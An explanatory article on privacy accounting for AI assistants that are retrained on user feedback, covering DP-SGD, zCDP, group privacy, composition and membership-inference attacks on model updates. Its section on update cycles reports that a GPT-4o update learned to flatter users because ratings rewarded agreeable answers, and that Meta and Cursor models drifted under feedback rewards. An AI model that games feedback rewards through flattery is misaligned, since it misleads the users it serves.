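# Privacy accounting for assistants that keep learning from user feedback

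## What has to be accounted for when an assistant keeps learning from its users?

Privacy accounting keeps a running total of how much a series of published results could reveal about the people whose data went into them. It rests on differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. DP guarantees that any output of a computation is almost equally likely whether or not the input included one person's data, or one record. The published results may be census tables, usage statistics or machine-learning models. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train neural networks under such a guarantee. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains how to judge organisations' DP claims.

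AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A company first trains such a model on a very large body of text, then adjusts it using judgments, often from paid labelers, about which answers are good. Some companies now also collect these judgments from the public and repeatedly retrain the assistant on what its users liked, rejected or corrected. They release each new version to everyone, including people who might want to learn something about the users behind the ratings. One version may reveal very little, but the exposure adds up over a long series of releases, many of them computed from the same people's reactions.

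### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Users give feedback on a deployed model when they rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers shown side by side, or keep or discard a suggested edit. The company stores each piece of feedback as a feedback record, which holds the prompt, the answer or answers shown, and the user's rating or choice. It trains a new model on the records it has collected, tests that model, and replaces the old one with it. The cycle then repeats with the new model, and each pass is called an update round.

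Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does the training in two stages, which Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, write out in formulas. The company first fits a reward model, a model that gives every answer a score r. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, the usual assumption is

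$$\Pr(a^+ \text{ preferred to } a^- \mid x)=s\big(r(x,a^+)-r(x,a^-)\big),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than another is chosen over it about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the next stage, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from π₀, the model it started as. The ideal end point has a closed form, in which each answer's probability under π₀ is multiplied by $e^{\eta r(x,a)}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Here η sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty.

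Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It starts from the same closed form and solves it for the score: if π is the ideal assistant, then r(x,a) equals (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two scores. So the company can put the assistant itself into the preference formula and minimise, summed over all recorded choices,

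$$-\log s\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid x)}\right).$$

For privacy, the main difference between DPO and RLHF is where the feedback records enter training. DPO uses them to directly update the weights of the model that the public will use, while RLHF uses them to train a reward model, whose scores are then used to train the assistant.

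### Five updates in a year, or one every five hours

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing signals. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company counted five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024.

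This episode is mostly discussed as a case of flattery, but it also shows how many routes user feedback can take into a release. The ratings served as a reward in training. Before launch, OpenAI also tested the candidate on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well. The decision to release the model therefore also depended on users' data, and a full privacy account would have to include it. Nor does the rollback reduce the privacy loss already incurred, because anyone could query the April version for several days and withdrawing a model does not take back its outputs.

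Cursor, a code editor, offers a much faster example. (*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November 2026.) *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from people's interactions with the current version. Software turns those interactions into rewards, and training uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, and the company ships new versions as often as every five hours. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied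 follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Run continuously, a five-hour cycle would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

Cursor has a technical reason to release new versions quickly. Its training method estimates how to improve a model from samples of that same model's behaviour, so once the weights change, the company has to deploy the new model to collect fresh data. This was already true of Tab, its autocomplete model, which handled over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives 1.5 to 2 hours for rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step. In the simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward comes directly from the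 user's keystroke, without a reward model or pairs of answers to compare. The three engineers called their approach unusual and wrote that most other providers relied on static datasets or paid labelers and released a new model every few months, so Composer's pace is best read as the fast end of the range.

Composer's engineers also intervened in the loop manually. At first they discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Because those examples never drew a negative reward, training produced a model that issued broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues then changed the rule to count broken commands as failures. The repair was sensible, but someone decided on it after looking at users' data, and an account that covers only the training arithmetic omits that decision. Neither OpenAI's post nor Cursor's describes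 any differential privacy in the loop.

The data used to train an assistant on user feedback can include people who gave no feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict whether a user would put a heart, a "Love" reaction, on an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. In a live test, the version with the strongest weight on this reward drew 28% more hearts than the baseline, but it also began ending conversations for no good reason. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. The team assembled a million training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, which left about 900,000 examples without one, so most of the people in the data had contributed without reacting. Each example could include up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

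### What a rating hands over

A user's verdict on a response is often a single bit, but the data sent with it is much larger, as the providers say fairly plainly on their own pages. The terms below come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying questions and answers, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. All four concern individual users.

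| Provider | What the company may train on | How long it keeps feedback data | What the user can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After a rating, the entire conversation | No period given | Training on new conversations, except those the user rates |
| Anthropic | After a rating, the entire related conversation, with custom styles and preferences | Up to 5 years | Training on chats in general; ratings come under separate terms |
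| Google | After feedback with "Keep Activity" off: the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and content from connected apps | Up to 3 years after review | Training on future chats, as long as the user sends no feedback |
| Cursor | No rating needed: prompts, editor actions, code snippets and codebase data | No period given | All training, through "Privacy Mode" |

At OpenAI and Google, a single tap on a feedback button can bring a conversation back into training after the user has opted out. Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, but if they press the thumbs button, it may use the chats for training and stores the conversation for up to five years. Cursor's privacy switch covers everything, with no exception for feedback, and is on by default for members of teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

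OpenAI reduces the personal information in its training data, Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the account. These precautions remove names more easily than other identifying details. Cho and Sun give the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, diagnosed two years ago, who asks about switching from one named drug to another type. The prompt contains no name, but a colleague could probably recognize the person in a few seconds. Separating records from accounts also makes privacy accounting harder, because a company that cannot tell which records came from the same person cannot limit how many that person contributes.

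Users can't remove their data from a trained model. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning off the training setting or deleting a chat keeps the data out of future training, but it stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. Protection against what a finished model reveals therefore has to come before or during training, which is when differential privacy (DP) is applied.

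### The guarantee

A DP guarantee is a comparison between two datasets that differ as little as possible. Abadi and colleagues call two datasets adjacent, or neighbouring, if one of them contains a single record that the other lacks. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run, that takes a dataset and outputs a model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

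$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta.$$

S could be all models that complete a certain sentence with a certain diagnosis. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record would have no effect, and the model could learn nothing from anyone. Leaving δ aside, the record can raise the probability of any outcome by about 10% with ε = 0.1, and by a factor of about 2.7 with ε = 1. Because the inequality holds in both directions, it also limits what an observer can conclude. With ε = 1, again leaving δ aside, someone who initially thinks a given record is equally likely to have been in the data or not can become at most 73% sure that it was, however closely they study the model.

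The number δ covers rare outcomes for which the bound on ε may fail, and it has to be very small. Suppose a procedure picked one of n records at random and published it in full. Swapping one person's record for another would change the output with probability only 1/n, so the procedure would meet the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it completely exposes somebody every time. This is why Abadi and colleagues want δ below 1/n, which is 10⁻⁹ for a billion feedback records.

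The definition of differential privacy allows a "record" to be a label, a conversation, or everything from one user. This choice, called the unit of privacy, changes what the user is promised.

The guarantee makes no assumption about what the observer already knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who knows the training procedure, holds the model's weights, and controls some or all of the other records. Such an adversary is somewhat plausible for a public assistant, because anyone can open accounts and submit feedback, and Han and colleagues report that user feedback is occasionally adversarial.

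### Clipping and noise

Abadi and colleagues intervene at every step of training, where the effect of one record is easy to control, instead of adding noise only to the finished weights. They explain that nobody has a useful, tight bound on how much one record can change the finished weights of a neural network. Without such a bound, the noise would have to be large enough for the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

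At each step the procedure draws a random batch of about L records and computes for each one a gradient g, the list of weight changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that record. It then applies two operations. Clipping shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a cap C down to length C and leaves shorter ones alone. After that the procedure sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every coordinate, and divides by L:

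$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)},\qquad \tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\,z^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Training updates the model using the noisy average. The noise multiplier z is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the cap C. Engineers often clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and clipping the average is usually enough for those purposes. Privacy requires clipping each record's gradient before summing, because otherwise adding or removing one record could change the sum by more than C.

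The noise in the sum does not depend on the number of records, so larger batches reduce the noise in the average. With z = 7 and 10,000 records, each coordinate of the average has noise of 0.0007 C. A feedback loop like Composer's needs large batches anyway, because its training signal is already noisy.

### What comes free afterwards

Anything computed from a private output without going back to the data has the same privacy guarantee as that output. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this property, called post-processing, among those inherent in the definition. For any function f of the output M(d), f(M(d)) falls in a set S exactly when M(d) falls in the set T of outputs that f maps into S. The definition already bounds the probability that M(d) falls in T, because it applies to every set of outputs. If f is random, the same argument holds for each fixed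 outcome of its coin flips, and averaging over those outcomes preserves the bound.

If a deployed assistant's weights are differentially private with respect to its training data, so are all its answers, however many people query it and however cleverly. This guarantee does not cover what a user types into the current conversation. The same property gives RLHF an advantage. Cho and Sun apply differential privacy only when fitting the reward model, then use that model to choose among answers from the original assistant, which uses no additional privacy budget.

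The condition about not going back to the data is easy to break in practice. Han and colleagues, for example, trained their assistant against the heart-predicting reward model on prompts that came partly from production traffic. Even if the reward model is private, a second stage like this uses users' text again and needs its own entry in the account. A live test also needs an entry if its results decide which version to deploy.

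### Who adds the noise

In the procedure above, the company holds the raw records and adds the noise itself. This is central DP. It protects users from anyone who sees the model, but users still have to trust the company with their raw records. In local DP, each device adds noise before sending anything, so the server never sees a true value.

The oldest local method is randomised response, which Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Each device reports its user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), about 73% for ε = 1, and otherwise reports the opposite. A single report is weak evidence of how that user voted, but the server can correct the total because the error rate is known. With a million votes and ε = 1, the corrected count of thumbs-up has a standard deviation of about 960 votes. A trusted server could count the true votes and add noise with a standard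 deviation of about 1.4 votes for the same ε. The gap widens with the square root of the number of voters.

Another reason local DP fits an assistant badly is that a model running on the company's servers has to receive the prompt to answer it. Noise added on the device could hide the user's verdict from the company, but not the conversation. According to Cho and Sun, studies that protect only the preference label often use randomised response, while studies that protect the whole record typically use noisy gradients.

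### One number that adds up

ε and δ are good for stating a guarantee and clumsy for keeping accounts. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed a version with a single cost, ρ, called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). It works with the privacy loss: for a given output, the logarithm of how much more probable that output is under d than under d′. The loss is itself random, because the output is. Requiring ε-DP with δ = 0 means that the loss may never exceed ε. Under ρ-zCDP the loss may occasionally be large, but its tail may be no heavier than that of a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. In symbols, with Z for the loss and for every α > 1,

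$$\mathbb E\big[e^{(\alpha-1)Z}\big]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho}.$$

Gaussian noise meets this condition exactly. If one record can move a sum by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation τ, then ρ = Δ²/(2τ²). With clipping, Δ is C and τ is zC, so the cap cancels:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2z^2}.$$

The value of ρ depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Cho and Sun treat two datasets as neighbours if one record is replaced, rather than added or removed. Replacing a record can change the clipped sum by 2C instead of C, so the same noise gives a ρ four times as large. Anyone comparing two published budgets has to check which definition each one uses.

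To get back to ε, one asks how likely the loss is to exceed it. The condition on Z limits that probability to at most $e^{-(\varepsilon-\rho)^2/(4\rho)}$ for any ε above ρ. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives the conversion

$$\varepsilon\le\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

A noise multiplier of about 7.1 gives ρ = 0.01. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 0.01 + 2√(0.01 × 23.03) ≈ 0.97. With δ = 10⁻⁵ the same mechanism has ε ≈ 0.69, so an ε quoted without its δ means little. Cutting the noise multiplier to 1 raises ρ to 0.5 and, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε to about 7.3. At that ε, one record could make an outcome well over a thousand times more probable.

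The 0.97 covers one noisy sum over one set of records. Training a single version takes many such sums, and an operator adds up their ρ values, then converts the total to ε once.

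## What can the model versions reveal, and what should the guarantee protect?

Anyone who records an assistant's outputs before an update can repeat the same queries afterwards and compare the results. Some of the differences come from the feedback that the company added in between. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of this problem. It covered small language models, including some about the size of those that suggest the next word on a phone.

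### Comparing two versions

The attacker in these experiments can query two versions of a model, M and M′. The training data of M′ contains everything that M learned from plus some new text, and the attacker wants the new text. For any opening words, both versions return the probability of every possible next token. The researchers define the differential score of a phrase as the total increase in the probabilities of its tokens:

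$$DS(t_1\ldots t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M'(t_i\mid t_1\ldots t_{i-1})-M(t_i\mid t_1\ldots t_{i-1})\big].$$

A five-token phrase scores the maximum of 5 only if the update turned each token from practically impossible into certain. Scoring every possible phrase would take far too long, so the attacker builds phrases one token at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring beginnings at each step. The attacker doesn't need to know what the company added.

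To test the search, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted invented sentences, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in the second model's training data. In most tests, the planted sentence scored higher than any other phrase. Sentences made of rare words were the easiest to find. One scored 2.83 when it occurred five times in 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and 3.91 when it occurred fifty times.

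Real messages leaked too. The team added posts from a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics to the Reddit data, then searched for phrases beginning with "Turkey". The second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which appears six times in the posts and never in the Reddit comments. When the search used only the updated model, the phrase was not among the first 10,000 results.

Mixing the private text with public text gave no protection when the team retrained from scratch. A planted sentence scored 3.04 both with no extra public data and with as much public data as the original training set. Continuing to train the old model on the new data, which takes less compute, exposed the sentence slightly more. A further round of training on other data before release did help, cutting the score from 3.27 to 0.26. An attacker who never sees the version made directly after someone's feedback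 came in therefore learns much less about that feedback, at least by this method. A company that ships after every update round, as Cursor can with Composer, gives attackers access to these versions.

Honouring a user's deletion request may also expose the data they wanted gone. If a company retrains its model without that data, anyone who still has the old version can compare it with the new one and look for what disappeared.

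### Whether and when a record entered training

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker an easier task, membership inference. The attacker already has a complete record and only wants to know whether the update included it. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if all the records came from patients with a certain disease.

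An average shows why an earlier version helps an attacker. Suppose a company publishes the average rating given by a million users, and later the average for the same users plus ten new ones. Each average alone reveals almost nothing about any user. But multiplying each average by its number of users and subtracting the first result from the second gives the exact total of the ten new ratings, because the other million ratings cancel out and so don't hide it.

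Subtraction works less neatly on neural networks, so Jagielski and colleagues compared how well the two versions fit the record. A model's loss on a record is a number that falls as the fit improves, and a record from the update should show an unusually large fall between the old version and the new one. They tested this on small images of clothing, half of them taken from the update. The best attack on the new version alone was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using both versions raised accuracy to 79% for an update of ten images and 70% for an update of 320. Small updates thus look more dangerous than large ones, which suggests less risk for Composer, whose cycles take in billions of tokens, than for a company that makes frequent updates from a handful of users.

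An attacker who has every version of the model can also work out when a record was added. After eight updates to a photo classifier, the attack identified both membership and the right update 38% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. With medical data, the date might show when someone fell ill. The attack's accuracy also rose, from 56% to 69% in one set of tests, as the researchers made the new data less like the old. Together with the result on rare words, this suggests that the most exposed people are those whose feedback least resembles the data the model was already trained on.

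Both attacks use numerical scores, such as probabilities or losses. Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an attacker who sees only whether each version classifies a record correctly gains nothing from having the older version. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that their search worked less well when the updated model returned only its few most likely tokens. A chat window shows text but no probabilities, so an attacker using one has less information. Even so, *Leaky Students* (2026) reports detectable membership leakage from queries that return only text. The models in that study were trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from its own attempts with guidance from another model. The records were questions with reference answers, not users' preferences.

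### Tests on preference records

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership test for preference data. For a prompt x with preferred answer a⁺ and rejected answer a⁻, the attacker computes

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi(a^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(a^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid x)},$$

where π is the assistant and π₀ is a reference model, ideally the one from which preference training started. Training on a record tends to raise the first ratio relative to the second, so a large Δ suggests that the record was in the data.

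The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, trained by DPO on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, the AUROC was 0.93 when the attacker had both answers and 0.80 with only the preferred one, so having the rejected answer too helps the attacker considerably. When the team trained the same model by RLHF, using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, the AUROC was 0.52. The RLHF model's answers also earned a higher average reward than the DPO model's, so in this test lower leakage did not come with lower quality.

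The gap is consistent with DPO's more direct use of feedback records. But DPO leaked less on a second dataset, in which the preferred texts were positive film reviews. The AUROC for Mistral-7B there was only 0.56. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the easiness of the task. The model could tell most preferred texts from rejected ones after a fifth of one pass through the data, so learning the task required little memorisation of individual examples. If they are right, the most useful feedback in a feedback loop may leak more, because it is the kind that the current model could not have predicted.

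The test needs probabilities from both π and π₀, so Feng and colleagues present it as an attack on openly published models. In a feedback loop, the previous release is the natural choice for π₀, so an operator that exposes probabilities for each version gives an attacker both sets. The reference model does not have to be exact, since the AUROC on Stack Exchange pairs was still between 0.86 and 0.88 when the team used a model of a different size from the same family.

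### What passes through a reward model

The most reassuring evidence comes from Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. Their attacker knows the beginning of a training record, gives it to the model and reads the continuation. They count a record as memorised if the continuation differs from the original by no more than about a tenth of its characters and a control model that never trained on the record fails to produce it. Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model, memorised 17.6% of a set of synthetic programs when the team fine-tuned it on them directly. It memorised 0.9% when the team used the programs only to train the reward model and their opening lines as prompts for reinforcement learning. The team also planted invented file paths containing people's names, and the memorisation rate for these fell from 50% to zero.

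Pappu and colleagues then trained two other models directly on the preferences with IPO, a close relative of DPO. These models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs, but only 0.6% of the file paths. They conclude that reward-model training may be a suitable place to use sensitive user data. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' comparison and is a fair reason to prefer RLHF where a company has the choice. But RLHF does not undo earlier exposure. Between 43% and 47% of the programs that a model had memorised in ordinary fine-tuning remained memorised after reinforcement learning.

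A test for near-verbatim copies also misses cases where a model repeats somebody's diagnosis in other words. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, then compared the output with the published training data. They found at least ten times as many matches when they judged similarity by meaning as when they judged it by spelling. They also found that models reproduced questions from a reinforcement-learning dataset word for word. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and gives the model no obvious reason to learn the questions. For some questions, training had raised the model's probability of generating them from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

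These results don't mean that Pappu and colleagues' 0.9% should be 9%. Barbero and colleagues extracted instructions and mathematics problems rather than people's preferences, and their attack needs control over the turn markers, which closed services normally don't give users. A model can also produce text with the same meaning as a record without having memorized it, a possibility the control model was meant to rule out.

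Some services also use the reward model after training, to pick which of the assistant's several answers the user sees. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that every such choice reveals a little about the preferences the reward model was trained on, and that nothing limits the total over a long run of queries. If the company trained the reward model with DP, that guarantee does limit the total, because picking answers is post-processing.

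The low figures in these studies come from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise them. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that attacks demonstrate leakage and audits put a lower bound on it, but neither can replace a proof of an upper bound. A company also cannot assume that actual leakage stays far below the proven limit. Jagielski and colleagues ran their attack on models trained with DP, at ε between 0.12 and 1.09. Where the update used only new data, the leakage they could demonstrate came within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the guaranteed maximum, compared with a factor of 5 to 10 in earlier audits of single models.

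### Four things a company could protect

A proof has to specify what it hides, and that depends on the unit of privacy.

| Unit of privacy | How neighbouring datasets differ | What can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | One verdict is reversed | The prompt, the answers and the fact that someone rated them |
| Feedback record | One prompt, with its answers and verdict | Anything that recurs across a person's records |
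| One user's data within a time window | All of one person's records from, say, one day | Anything that recurs from day to day |
| Everything from one user | All of one person's records | What other people's records contain about that person |

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, make the case for protecting the label alone. They call two records preference neighbours if the prompt and the two answers are the same and only the verdict differs, so that t = (x, a⁺, a⁻) becomes t′ = (x, a⁻, a⁺). A randomised procedure M satisfies ε-preference privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of outputs,

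$$\Pr[M(t)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(t')\in S].$$

A version for whole datasets applies the same inequality to two datasets that differ only in one reversed verdict. The definition doesn't need δ, because the secret is a single bit and simple procedures can hide it with ε alone. The attacker knows the prompt and both answers, sees the finished model and all intermediate versions, and wants to know which answer the person chose. The attacker's odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever they believed beforehand. With ε = 1, an attacker who was 90% sure of the choice can become at most 96% sure.

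This attacker could also use the sign of Feng and colleagues' Δ to guess the verdict. A good assistant leans towards the better answer even if it never trained on the record, so a correct guess does not prove a leak. The definition accounts for this by comparing the output with what it would have been if training had used the opposite verdict.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the text in preference data is often public. In a summarisation dataset used by OpenAI, the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model wrote the summaries, and only the annotators' choices are private. On a politically charged prompt, such a choice may reveal a person's beliefs. Standard DP would make the model worse by adding noise to hide text that anyone can read. Hiding only the choice requires much less noise, because reversing it changes a record's DPO gradient along a single direction, which the text alone determines.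 However, companies often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before they start DPO, which reveals the annotators' choices. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both answers equally.

The paper says that label protection is insufficient when the prompts or answers are sensitive. With a public assistant, they often are. Cho and Sun observe that label protection suits paid annotators, but they want to protect the person who wrote the prompt. Their example prompt describes a software engineer with Parkinson's disease, hand tremors, disturbed sleep and a fear of side effects, and the assistant's reply repeats the diagnosis and the patient's age group. A model could reproduce all of this and still satisfy preference privacy, as long as nobody could tell which of two replies the patient preferred. Cho and Sun therefore protect the prompt, both answers and the preference together.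 *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) does the same, against an attacker who sees the tuned model's outputs.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different people. A company that asks volunteers to compare answers to prewritten questions can reasonably protect only the label. When an assistant learns from its users' own conversations, the guarantee should cover at least the whole record.

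### Twenty records from one person

Record-level protection is still incomplete, because people who use an assistant every day may leave many records about the same illness, employer or marriage. The guarantee protects any one of these records, and the protection it implies for all of them together is called group privacy. When δ = 0, a procedure with a guarantee of ε for one record has a guarantee of kε for any k records.

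With ρ the cost grows faster. Take one noisy sum of clipped gradients, with the cap C and the noise multiplier z from the previous section. If a user has k records in the sum, and all their gradients point the same way, together they can move it by kC. The formula for Gaussian noise then gives

$$\rho_k=\frac{(kC)^2}{2z^2C^2}=k^2\,\frac{1}{2z^2}=k^2\rho.$$

The same rule holds for zCDP in general, so it also applies to a complete training run. For a run with a record-level ρ of 0.01, converting to ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives the following values.

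| Records from one user in the run | ρ for that user | ε for that user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 73.0 |

For a user with 20 records, ε thus rises from about 1 to about 23. At that level the user's data could make some outcome roughly ten billion times more probable, which is no useful protection. If a company advertised "ε below 1" for this run, the claim would be true for each record but would mislead users who contributed many records.

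Working in ρ and converting to ε at the end keeps δ, the allowance for failure, where the company set it. Multiplying 0.97 by 20 gives a slightly lower ε of 19.4, but multiplying ε alone is valid only when δ = 0. With a positive δ, the allowance grows too, and here it would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.016.

The factor k² is a worst case. If the 20 gradients were all at right angles to one another, they would move the sum by √20 C instead of 20C, so ρ would be 0.2 and ε about 4.5. Gradients from records on unrelated subjects may be close to right angles, but those from someone who makes the same complaint every day will not be, and the guarantee has to hold for that person too.

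Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had the same problem when they tested DP against their own attack. They protected single sequences of text at ε = 5, but had planted their test sentence 50 times, and they note that the guarantee does not formally cover a repeated sentence. Even so, the sentence's differential score fell from 3.94 to 0.00045 at ε = 5, and to 0.0021 at ε = 111. Noise can evidently stop an attack even where the formal guarantee is very weak. The test is hard to interpret, though, because the noise also cut the models' accuracy at predicting the next word from about 23% to 12% or 13%, and the models mostly produced very common words.

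A company can give heavy users the same guarantee as everyone else in several ways. It can add more noise, but bringing a user with 20 records back to ρ = 0.01 takes a noise multiplier of 141 instead of 7.1. It can accept only one record per person in each run and discard the rest. Or it can add up each user's gradients first and clip the total to C, so that the original noise gives ρ = 0.01 for each person, however many records they left. Someone with 20 ratings then has no more influence than someone with one, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. The last two methods require the company to link records to a person, or at least to a device, as some keyboard systems do.

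Protecting everything from one user is closest to what most people would take a privacy promise to mean, but it is also the hardest promise to keep for an assistant that never stops learning, because the same person may return in every update round for years. A compromise is to cover all of one person's records within a time window, such as a day or a week, and restart the privacy accounting with each new window. A day would suit a service like Google's, where feedback can include the previous 24 hours of chats. A daily guarantee can hide the evening when someone first asked about a lump, but it gives much weaker protection to a patient who asks about chemotherapy every week for half a year.

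## How fast does the privacy cost grow over many updates?

If someone leaves feedback in every round, how much a year of model versions can reveal about them depends on the number of rounds and on composition, the rules for calculating the total privacy loss from several computations on the same data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves the main rules.

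Suppose again that an operator clips each user's total contribution to a round and uses a noise multiplier of about 7.1. Each round then adds ρ = 0.01 to the user's privacy loss, which for a single round means ε ≈ 0.97 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. A real round has many training steps, and the 0.01 has to cover all of them, so 100 steps on the same data would each need a noise multiplier of about 71. The operator would run 12 rounds a year if it updated the assistant monthly, 52 if weekly, and 1,752 if every five hours, as Cursor can with Composer.

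### Adding the ε values

Basic composition separately adds up the ε values and the δ values of all the rounds. For a user whose feedback enters all 52 weekly rounds, it gives an ε of about 50.

The rule follows from the definition of privacy loss as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The loss from k rounds is therefore the sum of the losses from each round. If no round's loss can exceed ε₀, the total cannot exceed kε₀.

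An ε of 50 allows one person's data to make some outcome 5 × 10²¹ times more probable, which protects nobody. Yet basic composition is the best possible rule if δ has to be zero. Steinke shows this with an example in which one person's data raises each of k counts by one. Each count gets noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve. Some outputs reach the full loss of kε₀, but only if the noise in every count is positive, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or less than one in four quadrillion for 52 counts. A small positive δ lets the operator ignore such outcomes, so the bound on ε can be much lower.

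### Why the total grows more slowly

With Gaussian noise and ρ = 0.01, the loss in one round follows a bell curve with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.14, if the user's clipped gradient has the full length C. About 47% of the time the loss is negative, which means the observer's evidence favors the wrong conclusion. The ε of 0.97 is almost seven standard deviations above the mean. Basic composition adds up 52 of these extreme values, as if such an unlikely loss could occur every week.

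Over many rounds, good and bad luck partly cancel. The means add up in proportion to k, but the standard deviation of the sum grows only with √k. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan turned this into the advanced composition theorem in 2010. In Steinke's slightly sharper version, k rounds that each satisfy DP with ε₀ together have

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12 k\varepsilon_0^2+\varepsilon_0\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}.$$

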